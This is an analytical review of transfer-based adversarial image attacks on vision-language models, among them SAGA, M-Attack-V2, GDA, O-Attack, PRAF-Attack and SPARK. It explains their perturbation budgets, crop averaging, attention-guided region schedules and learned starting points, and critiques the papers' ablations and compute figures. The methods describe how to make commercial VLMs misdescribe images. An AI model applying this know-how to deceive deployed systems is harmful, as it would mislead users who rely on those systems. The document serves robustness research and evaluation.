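Even 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 use about 2.7 times as many source passes as 500 steps of M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 also runs two forward passes on the auxiliary pictures for each of its 4,000 source passes, which widens the gap in total passes.

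At equal compute, counting only source passes, M-Attack would get more than 1,300 steps. It might not gain much from them, since its results seem to level off at around 500. In that case, M-Attack-V2's lead would have to come from something extra steps can't replace, such as its surrogates, auxiliary targets or Adam. M-Attack with Adam, four encoders and ten times as many steps would be a more informative baseline for ten crops than M-Attack with 500 steps.

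With two crops per step, M-Attack-V2 takes 24 seconds per image, and M-Attack takes 22. Zhao and colleagues measured both times on one graphics card that processed 32 images at once. By their formula, a two-crop step takes ten units of compute per encoder, compared with three for a step of M-Attack, so a 9% increase in time is surprisingly small. They give no time for ten crops, the setting they used for their main results.

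The success rates for two crops are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. On Claude 3.7, the two-crop version gained 13 points over M-Attack, which would put it at 50% if M-Attack had the 37% success rate reported elsewhere. Yet the ablation without averaging over crops reached 66%. On GPT-4o, the stated six-point gain would raise M-Attack from 95% to an impossible 101%. The baseline in this test must have been different, so the results do not show how much of its success M-Attack-V2 keeps with two crops instead of ten.

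## Where random placement spends the permitted pixel change

Averaging over several crops improves the direction of each step. Kwak and colleagues try to improve where in the image the steps are applied. Their Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA) uses the same surrogate models, step size and number of steps as M-Attack, but it replaces random crops with a planned sequence of regions, starting with those that a VLM draws on most when it describes the image.

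### What an update in a weak region uses up

SAGA is motivated by the perturbation budget, which limits how much each pixel can change. A pixel whose updates all go in the same direction reaches its limit after 16 of the 300 steps, and M-Attack's random crops apply many updates to regions with little influence on the answer. Kwak and colleagues conclude that pixels in these regions can reach their limit early without changing the description much, so an attack must choose both where to change the image and in what order.

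Sign updates add to the problem because they move a pixel in the sky by a full step even if its gradient is tiny. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the trade-off for image classifiers. Taking signs lets an attack use the largest possible change, but it leaves few possible directions, only eight for two pixels. A step therefore usually points somewhat away from the gradient, and the attack needs more steps and a larger permitted pixel change to succeed.

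Each pixel has its own limit, so changing the sky by 16 doesn't reduce how much the pixels of a dog in the foreground can change. When a pixel reaches its limit, a gradient of the opposite sign can still move its value back. An update to the sky does add visible noise, and it can waste one of the 300 steps if the crop contains little else.

### A pixel moved by coin tosses

Kwak and colleagues measure how much room an attack has used with the saturation ratio:

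saturation ratio = average over all pixels of min( |δ| / ε, 1 ).

Since clipping keeps every change within ε, this ratio equals the average pixel change divided by ε. In their measurements, it rises quickly for M-Attack and FOA-Attack and then levels off, while SAGA's rises more steadily and ends lower. They take this as evidence that random placement uses up much of the budget regardless of which regions matter.

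A useful comparison is an attack with no sense of direction at all. Suppose a coin toss decides each update of a pixel. Heads raises its value by 1, tails lowers it by 1, and the pixel stays where it is if the toss would take it past 16 in either direction. After enough tosses, all 33 values from −16 to 16 are equally likely. The average size of the change is then

2 · (1 + 2 + … + 16) / 33 = 8.24,

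which is 0.52 of the limit. The ratio is about 0.35 after 50 tosses, 0.45 after 100 and 0.52 after 300, so it also rises quickly and then levels off.

The paper's distortion table gives the average change and the root mean square change for each attack. These figures must use a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, because M-Attack's root mean square change of 0.0372 matches its reported peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.59 only on that scale. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is a quality score calculated from the root mean square change. On this scale, ε is 0.0627.

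| Attack | Average change | Divided by ε | Root mean square change | Divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.0317 | 0.51 | 0.0372 | 0.59 |
| FOA-Attack | 0.0321 | 0.51 | 0.0376 | 0.60 |
| SAGA | 0.0269 | 0.43 | 0.0330 | 0.53 |
| Coin tosses (calculated) | 0.0323 | 0.52 | 0.0373 | 0.60 |

M-Attack matches the coin tosses almost exactly on both measures. This does not prove that its updates are random, because M-Attack often makes a VLM describe the target image and coin tosses would not. The target's content lies in how the changes are arranged across the picture, which their average size does not measure. In the measurements of Zhao and colleagues (2026), AttackVLM also comes to between 0.54 and 0.57, although it uses no random crops.

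The match suggests that few pixels move steadily in one direction. If 56% of every pixel's updates went in the same direction throughout the attack, as in the simple model of one-crop steps, the ratio would be about 0.78. Either a pixel's preferred direction changes as the image changes, or only a minority of pixels have a strong one.

A ratio of 0.51 also leaves much of the permitted change unused. In the coin-toss model, the average pixel has used half of its permitted change. Only two of the 33 possible values are at the limit, so at any moment about 6% of pixels cannot change further in one direction.

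SAGA's ratio may be lower because it updates only the pixels in the current region, so many pixels receive fewer updates than they would in M-Attack. A pixel moved by coin tosses has a ratio of 0.43 after about 90 tosses, so a low ratio doesn't require better-placed updates. The lower ratio still helps an attacker who wants to avoid notice. SAGA changes pixels by 15% less on average than M-Attack, and it has the best score on all six measures of distortion and image quality that Kwak and colleagues report.

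### Finding the regions that a VLM uses

SAGA chooses its regions by cross-modal attention, the weights a VLM gives to each part of the image while producing text. Before the attack starts, it uses the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the source image. For each word or word fragment of the description, SAGA takes the weights that one layer of the language model assigns to the image patches, averages them over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the same mechanism), and scales them to add up to 1. It then averages these weights over the whole description. The resulting map is made without the victim model and stays fixed throughout the attack.

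Kwak and colleagues tested whether high attention marks sensitive regions. They paired each of ten source images with each of five target texts and picked 20 random regions for each of the 50 pairs. They then took a single gradient step inside each region and recorded how much the attack's loss changed. In most layers of the three open VLMs they examined, steps in regions with higher attention tended to change the loss more.

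For each model, they then used the layer with the strongest correlation, which was layer 29 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Picking the best of many layers probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would on new images. The 1,000 regions also come from only ten pictures, so they are far from independent.

### Where the attention goes next

If an attack changes only the most attended region, or hotspot, the rest of the picture can still support the original description. SAGA therefore moves on to other regions, and Kwak and colleagues justify the order with a property of softmax, the function that turns a layer's scores into weights. If patch i has the score z_i, its weight is

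a_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

The weights always add up to 1, so when the hotspot loses attention, other patches must gain it. Let m be the hotspot's share of the attention before the attack, and Δ the amount it loses. If the scores outside the hotspot stay the same, the weight of every other patch grows by the same factor:

new weight = a_i · (1 + Δ / (1 − m)).

Suppose the attack lowers the hotspot's share of attention from 0.5 to 0.3. Then Δ is 0.2, and the weight of each patch outside the hotspot grows by a factor of 1.4. A patch with a weight of 0.010 rises to 0.014, and one with 0.001 rises to 0.0014. The first gains ten times as much as the second, but the order of the patches outside the hotspot does not change, so an attacker who accepts this model can plan the whole sequence from the original attention map without measuring attention again.

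The assumption that other scores stay the same is only approximate, because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives it. Kwak and colleagues checked the formula on 1,000 image-text pairs by attacking the most attended tenth of the patches in each image. On average, this tenth held about 39% of the attention before the attack and 20% afterwards, so the formula predicts that attention on each of the other patches rises by 32%. It actually rose by 43% for the next tenth and by 27% for the remaining four fifths.

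The formula therefore gets the direction and approximate size right. Kwak and colleagues emphasise that a patch in the next tenth gained, on average, 2.47 times as much attention as one in the remaining area. But the remaining area is eight times as large as that tenth, so by the same averages it received about three quarters of the attention that the hotspot lost.

Predictions for individual images are less accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.363 for the next tenth, so the formula accounts for only about 13% of the variation between images there. The correlation was 0.702 for the remaining four fifths.

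Kwak and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.409 for everything outside the hotspot taken together, but it should be exactly 1. The weights add up to 1, so the rest of the picture must gain exactly what the hotspot loses, as the formula also predicts. The calculation must therefore have differed from its description.

In a comparison test, attacks on random regions also drew attention away from the original hotspot. Most of that attention moved to areas that had received little before, rather than to the next most attended region. This supports the idea that attacking the hotspot produces a more orderly shift, though it doesn't show that following the shift makes an attack more successful.

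### Thirty regions with ten steps each

SAGA divides the attack into ten stages. The first stage is limited to the most attended 10% of patches, the second to the most attended 20%, and so on until the tenth covers the whole picture. In each stage SAGA selects the three regions with the highest average attention, but the area that any two regions share must be less than 30% of the area they cover together.

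This gives 30 regions, and each receives ten of the 300 steps. SAGA still crops at random, but only within the current region. A pixel can change by at most 10 in ten steps, so no pixel can go from its original value to its limit during a single visit to a region.

Kwak and colleagues varied the number of stages and regions. They also tried an attack that stayed on a single hotspot throughout. The table shows the average ASR on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, at a threshold of 0.5.

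| Stages | Regions per stage | Steps per region | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hotspot | 1 | 300 | 35% |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 42% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 49% |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 46% |

The two best schedules are the ones that leave a region before its pixels can use up their 16 steps. This fits the budget argument well, but shorter visits also mean more regions, so the improvement could equally come from covering more of the image. The schedule with 30 stages is at a slight disadvantage because 90 regions with three steps each use only 270 of the 300 steps.

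### How much the choice of region matters

Kwak and colleagues tested the argument most directly by keeping the ten stages and changing only which regions the attack visits. They compared the most attended regions with random regions and with the least attended ones. The next table combines these results with those of M-Attack and the single hotspot.

| Where the attack makes its changes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
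|---|---|---|
| Random crops of the whole picture (M-Attack) | 36% | 57% |
| One fixed hotspot | 31% | not reported |
| Random regions in stages | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Least attended regions in stages | 46.2% | 60.5% |
| Most attended regions in stages (SAGA) | 51.8% | 64.8% |

An attack on only the most attended region did worse than M-Attack on all four VLMs in that test, averaging 35% compared with 39%. This suggests that changes outside the important regions aren't the main problem. The per-pixel limit may explain the result, because an attack confined to one region leaves the permitted change in all other pixels unused and can't add it to the region it attacks.

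Perturbing random regions in stages raised the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash by 11 points over M-Attack. Choosing the most attended regions instead added fewer than five more points. Even perturbing the least attended regions, where changes should help least, gave a success rate 10 points above M-Attack's. Staging thus seems to matter more than avoiding random regions.

With 1,000 images, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 2.2 points if the samples are independent. Hotspots' advantage over random regions on Gemini 2.5 Flash is about twice that, so it is probably real but small. On Qwen3-VL-235B the advantage is 1.9 points, which is within sampling error. All three schedules presumably used the same images, which would make the actual standard error somewhat smaller.

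The test may understate the importance of location. The stages widen until they include the whole picture, so the three schedules may cover many of the same places towards the end and differ mainly in their early steps.

In another experiment, the attention map seemed to matter less. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the victim, SAGA succeeded on 61% of images using LLaVA-7B's map and 63% using LLaVA-13B's, close to the 62.9% that random regions had reached without any map. The map from Qwen3-VL-8B, which belongs to the victim's model family, did better, at 65%. Qwen3-VL-8B's map also gave the best results on the five commercial VLMs in the study, and averaging the maps of all three models did not help.

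The reason staging helps is less clear. Ten successive crops from one region show much of the same content, so their gradients may agree more than those of crops from the whole picture. The regions may also be smaller than M-Attack's crops, which would give the surrogates more detail. Or the attacks may have had different objectives. SAGA compares the picture with a target text, whereas M-Attack in its original form compares it with a target image. Kwak and colleagues say that SAGA leaves the surrogate objective unchanged, but if they ran M-Attack in its original form, SAGA would have had an advantage, because the judge scored every description against SAGA's target text.

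Kwak and colleagues also argue that SAGA succeeds because its changes are well placed rather than because it damages the image more generally. They measured how far each attack moved the image's embedding in CLIP ViT-L/14, and whether larger movements went with higher similarity scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SAGA moved the embedding least, by an average of 0.485 compared with 0.492 for M-Attack, and was the only attack with a statistically significant correlation between movement and score. But that correlation was 0.118, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the scores. FOA-Attack's was 0.055, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

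### More success with larger changes

In measurements by Zhao and colleagues (2026), SAGA and M-Attack-V2 both succeed more often than M-Attack, but SAGA changes the image less than M-Attack does, while M-Attack-V2 changes it more. The table gives the saturation ratio, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' average pixel changes, and the ASR on GPT-6 Astra at three perturbation budgets.

| ε | M-Attack, ratio | M-Attack-V2, ratio | M-Attack, ASR | M-Attack-V2, ASR |
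|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 4% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 23% | 44% |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 40% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the larger changes as fuller use of what the limit allows. Choosing the direction of each pixel update by coin toss would give ratios of 0.56, 0.53 and 0.52 for the three budgets. M-Attack's ratios are close to these, while M-Attack-V2's are clearly higher. This would be expected if momentum and averaging over crops make a pixel's updates agree more often, so a high ratio can be a sign of consistent steps rather than waste. Part of the increase may also come from M-Attack-V2's different optimiser and larger step size.

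In general, the ratio is a poor guide to success. SSA-CWA has a ratio of 0.94 at ε = 16 and succeeds on 11% of images on GPT-6 Astra, while AttackVLM has a lower ratio than M-Attack-V2 and succeeds on at most 2%. Kwak and colleagues are right that a large change can achieve very little, but this doesn't mean that smaller changes improve an attack. Under a per-pixel limit, the only benefit of using less than the permitted change is that the alteration is less visible.

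Even that benefit may be small for differences of this size. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 30% of M-Attack's images and 32% of M-Attack-V2's.

These results do not establish whether SAGA or M-Attack-V2 is the better attack. Neither paper tests the other's attack, and they use different success thresholds and victim models. Jia and colleagues (2026) later compared their own method with seven other methods, including M-Attack-V2 but not SAGA, on 1,000 image pairs. An attack could also combine the two approaches by averaging over ten crops from each of SAGA's regions.

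### Giving some pixels a larger allowance

Zhang and colleagues' untargeted Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) allows larger pixel changes in some parts of the image than in others. This creates a trade-off that the ordinary limit lacks, because allowing less change in the sky makes it possible to allow more in the dog.

GDA first uses GPT-4o to write a short caption of the source image. It then uses Grad-ECLIP to estimate how much each patch contributes to CLIP's similarity between the image and the caption. Grad-ECLIP combines the attention that a patch receives with the gradient of the similarity. When Zhang and colleagues masked the patches with the highest scores, a VLM's captions lost more of their key words than when they masked random patches.

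These scores are also closer than the encoder's own attention to what a VLM uses. Grad-ECLIP's top 20% of patches had an overlap of 0.223 with LLaVA's, about twice the 0.112 for CLIP's attention but still far from complete agreement.

GDA turns the scores into a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel p. The allowance for that pixel is

ε(p) = r·ε + (1 − r)·ε · M(p) / (average of M).

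The first part is a basic allowance for every pixel, and the second distributes the rest according to the mask. The average over the whole picture is always ε. With r = 1, every pixel has the same limit, as in other attacks.

Zhang and colleagues use ε = 8 and, by default, r = 0.2. Suppose M is 1 in a quarter of the picture and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.25. Pixels outside that quarter may change by up to 0.2 · 8 = 1.6, while those inside it may change by up to 1.6 + 0.8 · 8 / 0.25 = 27.2, more than three times ε.

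Zhang and colleagues tested how this redistribution affects the attack by varying only r. The table gives the untargeted success rates.

| r | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (same limit everywhere) | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| 0.8 | 50.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| 0.6 | 51.2% | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| 0.4 | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.2 | 56.0% | 37.8% | 41.4% |

Replacing the uniform limit with r = 0.4 or r = 0.2 adds about six to eight points on each of the three victim models. The paper's main results for these models exactly match the row for r = 0.4, not the row for the stated default, but the two rows hardly differ.

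GDA alters how much each pixel may change, so its gain doesn't show that the same permitted change works better when it is better placed. If the average allowance is ε and no pixel may exceed ε, every pixel's allowance must be exactly ε. Any redistribution that keeps this average therefore allows some pixels to exceed the usual limit. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) also divides the allowance among regions, using a mask with several levels.

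It would also be unfair to run GDA and then clip every change to 8. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which studies attacks with a limit on the total change, explains that clipping a finished image discards part of the change without letting the optimiser place it elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't show what the attack could have achieved under the stricter rule. To avoid this, the study applies a cap on individual pixels after every update, together with the limit on the total.

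Larger pixel changes help GDA regardless of where the extra allowance comes from. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 raised its success on LLaVA from about 55% to 66%. Some of the six to eight points may therefore come from letting many pixels change by more than 8, rather than from choosing the right pixels.

The location of the changes may also matter more for GDA, which is untargeted, than for SAGA, which is targeted. An untargeted attack has to damage the evidence for the original description, which is in particular parts of the picture. A targeted attack also has to add evidence for something new, and it might be able to put that evidence almost anywhere. This would fit the small difference between hotspots and random regions in SAGA's tests.

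A better test of GDA's placement would use the same mixture of large and small allowances but assign them to random parts of the picture. If the attack then did no better than with a uniform limit, GDA's gain would have to come from using the caption to choose the regions.

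## Other ways to organise the search

M-Attack-V2 averages over crops to make each step more stable, and SAGA selects which regions the steps change. Other methods from 2026 alter the surrogate encoders, the features that the attack compares, or the starting point of the search. All of them still use random crops somewhere, so none shows what an attack without randomness would achieve.

### Random changes to the encoder

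O-Attack makes the search more random than M-Attack does. At every step, Nie and colleagues apply dropout to the surrogates, so the same crop gives a slightly different embedding each time. Each encoder's dropout rate is random, between zero and a cap that rises during the attack from 10% to 15% for the largest of the three CLIP encoders and from 5% to 10% for the other two.

Each step also draws ten random crops of the source and ten of the target, and mixes captions of both images at random. The attack pulls the source image towards the target's captions and away from its own captions. The three encoders, the layers the attack compares and the schedule for the cap stay fixed.

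Three encoders and ten crops give 30 similarity scores per step. With μ for their average and σ² for their variance, the image part of the objective is

maximise μ − λσ².

The derivative with respect to one score s is (1/30)·(1 − 2λ(s − μ)), so scores below the average count for more. If λ is 1 and the average is 0.4, an encoder-crop pair that scores 0.2 has a weight of 1.4, and one that scores 0.6 has a weight of 0.6. The penalty therefore directs the attack towards the encoders and crops where it does worst.

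The spread of the 30 scores is different from the gradient variance that M-Attack-V2 reduces, because all 30 scores can be equal while their gradients point in unrelated directions. Some encoders also give higher similarities than others for any image, and the penalty pushes the search to reduce that difference even though it comes from the encoders.

Nie and colleagues removed parts of O-Attack and tested each version on six commercial VLMs. The table gives the average ASR at a threshold of 0.5. Every version in the table keeps the variance penalty.

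| Several late image layers | Captions | Dropout | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 59.8% |
| No | Yes | No | 60.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 71.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 64.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.4% |

M-Attack averaged 39.7% with the same three encoders. The simplest version of O-Attack is 20 points better, but it differs from M-Attack in its optimiser (Adam) and its penalty, and presumably also in using ten crops per step. No version removes only the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

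Dropout probably adds less than the ten points that the reported scores imply (71.2% without it, 81.4% with it). The incomplete versions of the attack have whole-number percentages on every victim, which suggests that Nie and colleagues tested them on 100 images, whereas the complete attack's scores come from the main test on 1,000. Three other dropout schedules, also with whole-number scores, averaged between 72.7% and 75.8%, only 2 to 5 points better than no dropout. One of them used the chosen schedule's caps in reverse order. The researchers also picked the best schedule by its results on the victims.

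Even a gain of a few points is some evidence against the view that randomness itself limits these attacks. Averaging over crops leaves an encoder's own peculiarities in the gradient. Dropout makes some of these peculiarities vary, so averaging can reduce them too, much as adding another encoder would. O-Attack averages over 30 combinations in each step, and Adam's momentum averages over successive steps, whereas M-Attack acts on one crop at a time.

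Results for smaller versions of O-Attack fit this account. O-Attack averaged 71.7% with three crops per step instead of ten. It averaged 60.0% with ten crops but only one encoder, more than FOA-Attack's 46.2% with three encoders. These tests kept the other parts of O-Attack, so they don't show how much of the result depends on dropout.

### Comparing more than the last layer

In the second and third rows of the table, comparing several late image layers instead of only the last raised the average from 60.7% to 71.2%, apparently on the same 100 images. This result is cleaner than the one for dropout.

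Nie and colleagues chose the layers before the attack, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of pictures. It ignores rotation and overall scale, so it can compare layers whose outputs have different lengths. The last 15 image layers of the largest CLIP model were similar enough to use, as were the last four of each smaller model. The similarity between a surrogate and an open VLM was not always highest at the last layer, which may be why earlier layers help.

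PRAF-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, chooses its layers separately for each pair of source and target images. For every candidate layer, it computes the gradient that would bring the source's average patch features closer to the target's. It ranks the layers by how closely this gradient agrees with the last layer's gradient, and uses those ranked first, third and fifth. Skipping ranks avoids neighbouring layers that carry nearly the same information. The attack repeats the selection at the start of each of its three stages, but always with the unaltered source and the original target, so it must choose the same layers each time unless random crops affect the calculation.

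Within the chosen layers, PRAF-Attack compares patches in matching positions and keeps the 60% most similar. This is much simpler than FOA-Attack's optimal transport. Keeping the least similar patches instead made the attack worse at every percentage Wang and colleagues tried.

Removing the layer selection lowered the average ASR on five VLMs from 81.4% to 62.8%, and removing the patch filter lowered it to 76.2%. These tests used only 100 image pairs, but a drop of nearly 19 points is too large to be due to chance. The version without layer selection probably also lacked the patch comparison, which operates inside the selected layers.

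Using extra layers also adds little computation, because the encoder already computes all of them on the way to its final embedding, while every extra crop needs its own pass. Wang and colleagues measured 109 seconds per image for PRAF-Attack and 105 for M-Attack.

### Coarse structure before fine detail

PRAF-Attack replaces part of the target's variation with a fixed schedule but keeps the source crops random throughout. For the first hundred steps, it shrinks the target to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it again, which leaves uniform blocks four pixels wide. The next hundred steps use a resolution of 112, and the last hundred use the full 224. Wang and colleagues reason that fine detail early in the attack draws the search towards patterns specific to the surrogate.

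Using the full resolution from the start lowered the average attack success rate from 81.4% to 77.6%. It fell on all five victim models, but by only one image in a hundred on two of them. The resolution schedule probably helps a little, and the choice of layers matters far more.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, suppress fine detail in the gradient instead. Their FRA-Attack expresses the gradient as a sum of wave patterns and multiplies each pattern by

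(1 − d)^1.5,

where d runs from 0 for a uniform change to 1 for the finest pattern. A pattern at d = 0.25 keeps 65% of its strength, one at 0.5 keeps 35%, and one at 0.75 keeps about 13%. The filter is the same for every image and encoder. Its effect resembles the smoothing that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, since averaging neighbouring gradient entries also weakens fine patterns.

FRA-Attack instead keeps high frequencies, but in the sequence of patch embeddings rather than in the pixels. The low frequencies there represent what most patches have in common, which the whole-image embedding already covers. FRA-Attack uses optimal transport to match the ten strongest high-frequency components of the source to those of the target. These components replace FOA-Attack's clusters, which removes a minor source of randomness because K-means can return different clusters depending on where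 it starts.

On 1,000 image pairs and three commercial VLMs, the complete FRA-Attack averaged 57.4%. The average was 54.9% without the gradient filter and 53.6% without the high-frequency matching. On Gemini 3 Flash, however, the attack did slightly better without the filter.

The ASR is also sensitive to the strength of the filter. In a test on six VLMs with 100 pairs, it was 62.8% with no filter, 60.5% with an exponent of 0.5, 69.0% with 1.5 and 63.0% with 2. Part of this pattern is probably noise, since it would be strange for a weak filter to lower the ASR, a stronger one to raise it and a slightly stronger one still to barely change it. Two of the six VLMs were also among the three in the ablation, so the ablation favours the chosen exponent.

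Momentum made a much larger difference than either frequency component. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the average ASR on the three commercial VLMs fell from 60.0% to 38.0%, again on 100 pairs. FRA-Attack's momentum, like that of Xie and colleagues, keeps earlier gradients at full weight. M-Attack-V2, which already averages ten crops in each step, gained much less from adding momentum to sign updates. The two ablations differ in their victims and other components, but this is what one would expect if momentum and crop averaging remove the same noise. It is also the strongest sign in these ablations that steps based on a single crop are wasteful.

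### Choosing which view of the target to match

The noise is worse when one perturbation has to work on many source images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* identifies three random choices in such an attack: the source image, the crop of the source and the crop of the target. For each of 100 targets, the paper uses its method, TarVRoM-Attack, to optimise a perturbation on 20 source images, then tests it on 30 others.

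In each round, the method draws several random views of the target and adds one fixed view, a square around the point where the surrogate's attention is highest. It then pairs every source image with every view. It also uses token routing, which gives less weight to source patches that don't resemble anything in the target.

The ablation adds these parts one at a time. On unseen images, the ASR on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3 was 38.0% without any of them, 46.7% with several random views, 51.0% after adding the fixed view, 52.0% after adding token routing and 61.7% after adding a learned starting point. The random views and the starting point account for most of the improvement, and the fixed view for about four points.

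The published algorithm updates the perturbation after every pair of source image and view, so adding views increases both the variety and the number of updates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on unseen images after 300 rounds, and the number of updates calculated from the algorithm.

| Views per round | Updates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,000 | 42.0% | 39.3% |
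| 4 | 24,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| 8 | 48,000 | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| 16 | 96,000 | 61.7% | 60.7% |

Another test in the same paper helps separate the effect of varied views from that of more updates. With four views and only 50 rounds, or 4,000 updates, the ASR was 54.7% on GPT-4o and 49.0% on Gemini 2.0. Both figures are higher than those for two views with three times as many updates, so the variety of views must also matter. In the two-view setting, one view is the fixed square, so each round has only one random view. Using more than four to eight views adds little.

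### Learned starting points

A plain attack begins with no information about which changes are useful. TarVRoM-Attack learns a better starting perturbation with Reptile, a simple meta-learning method. It adapts the current starting perturbation to several targets, averages the results and moves the starting perturbation part of the way towards that average. After many repetitions, the attack can quickly reach many different targets from the learned perturbation.

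From the learned starting point, 50 rounds gave an attack success rate of 54.7% on GPT-4o. Starting from an unaltered image gave 25.0% after 50 rounds and 52.0% after 300. On Gemini 2.0, 50 rounds from the learned starting point and 300 from the unaltered image both gave 49.0%. The algorithm learns the starting point on the same pool of targets it later attacks, which may inflate these figures, although the paper reports that the method also works on new targets.

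Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a network called SPARK to produce a separate starting perturbation for each pair of images. SPARK takes the source image, the target's embeddings and a random perturbation, and improves the perturbation in four passes through the same network. Its input is still random, but the attack that follows no longer has to start from random noise. They trained it on 50,400 image pairs from 800 ImageNet categories, using PRAF-Attack's loss and a random crop after every pass.

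SPARK's perturbations succeeded 53.4% of the time without further optimisation, averaged over six open VLMs on 1,000 new pairs from the same categories. Fifty steps of PRAF-Attack raised this rate to 63.4%, whereas 300 steps from a random start reached 61.6%. After 600 steps, the rate was still higher from SPARK's start (70.2%) than from a random one (66.8%).

Wang and colleagues' published version of PRAF-Attack starts from the unaltered image rather than from noise. A uniformly random start changes each pixel by half the allowed maximum on average, and the attack may need some of its steps to undo this. A baseline that started from the unaltered image would have been a fairer comparison. TarVRoM-Attack used one and found a similar saving, so the baseline's random start probably doesn't explain all of it.

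SPARK's start also improved attacks with other objectives. After 300 steps, it raised the success rate of M-Attack-V2 from 50.5% to 65.8%, MPCAttack from 48.5% to 59.9% and PRAF-Attack from 61.6% to 69.0%. The first two attacks gained more, but the start also gave them the benefit of a loss that compares intermediate layers, which PRAF-Attack already uses. When Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with MPCAttack's loss instead, its success rate without further steps fell from 53.4% to 41.6%. The larger gains therefore combine the benefits of an informed start and a better objective, and the experiments do not separate them.

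Used alone, SPARK depends heavily on images being similar to its training data. Its success rate fell to 40.8% on ImageNet categories not seen in training and to 19.9% on ObjectNet, a different collection of photographs. As a starting point for PRAF-Attack, it still raised the success rate by 8 to 9 points on both. The gradient steps seem able to correct much of what the network gets wrong.

A larger network made the overfitting worse. Giving each of the four passes its own weights quadrupled the parameter count and lowered the loss on both training and validation images, but the success rate on the VLMs fell from 53.4% to 50.8%. As with AttackVLM, attacks that fit the surrogates better transferred less well.

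### Success per unit of compute

Running times are a poor basis for comparing these attacks. Nie and colleagues measured 283 seconds per image for M-Attack-V2, while Wang and colleagues, who used a different graphics card, measured 140. In Nie and colleagues' tests, O-Attack with three crops reached 71.7% in 86 seconds, while M-Attack-V2 reached 69.2% in 283.

Shahgir and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead, in trillions (TFLOPs). They plot success against compute on a logarithmic scale, tracing each attack's curve by adding gradient steps and SPARK's by adding network passes. The table gives some of the values on familiar categories. All the attacks use the same three encoders. For the rows that combine SPARK with PRAF-Attack, the compute is an estimate that assumes each step takes the same amount.

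| Attack | Gradient steps | TFLOPs per image | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, one pass | 0 | 0.16 | 42.2% |
| SPARK, six passes | 0 | 0.52 | 54.9% |
| SPARK, then PRAF-Attack | 50 | about 10 | 63.4% |
| MPCAttack | 300 | 56 | 48.5% |
| PRAF-Attack | 300 | 57 | 61.6% |
| SPARK, then PRAF-Attack | 300 | about 57 | 69.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 300 | 1,366 | 50.5% |

M-Attack-V2 uses 24 times as much compute as PRAF-Attack and succeeds less often. It uses the extra compute to process ten crops and additional targets in every step, while PRAF-Attack gets more information from each pass. At least with these surrogates, improving an attack by averaging over many crops takes a lot of compute.

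The figures for SPARK leave out the compute used in training, which can be estimated from the table. A step of PRAF-Attack takes about 0.19 TFLOPs, and training evaluates the same loss after each of the four passes, for about 0.8 TFLOPs per image pair. Running the network forwards and backwards four times adds roughly another 0.8. One round through all 50,400 pairs therefore takes about 80,000 TFLOPs, as much as 1,400 complete PRAF-Attacks from a random start.

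Starting from SPARK and stopping after 50 steps saves about 47 TFLOPs per image, so it takes about 1,700 images to recover the compute spent on one round of training. Networks usually need many rounds, and recovering the compute for fifty would take about 86,000 images. Shahgir and colleagues have uses on that scale in mind, such as protecting large image collections from automated scraping. For a few hundred images, running 300 steps from a random start would take less compute in total.

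## Attack success across many vision-language models

The SPARK tests cover six open VLMs. Five other tests each cover 8 to 24 victim models, including commercial ones. All five use ε = 16, 300 steps and M-Attack as a baseline, so their results can be compared relative to M-Attack.

### Six tests side by side

The table gives the mean ASR over the victim models in each test. "Surrogates" are the models used by the new attack, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

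| New attack | Victims | Image pairs | Surrogates | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 5 commercial, 5 open | 1,000 | 3 CLIPs | 42% | – | 52% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 6 commercial | 100 | 4 CLIPs | 62% | 81% | 81% |
| O-Attack | 24, commercial and open | 1,000 | 3 CLIPs | 44% | 68% | 80% |
| PRAF-Attack | 6 commercial, 6 open | 1,000 | 3 CLIPs, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | 50% | 67% | 81% |
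| FRA-Attack | 9 commercial, 6 open | 1,000 | 3 CLIPs | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| SPARK, then PRAF-Attack | 6 open | 1,000 | 3 encoders | – | 51% | 69% |

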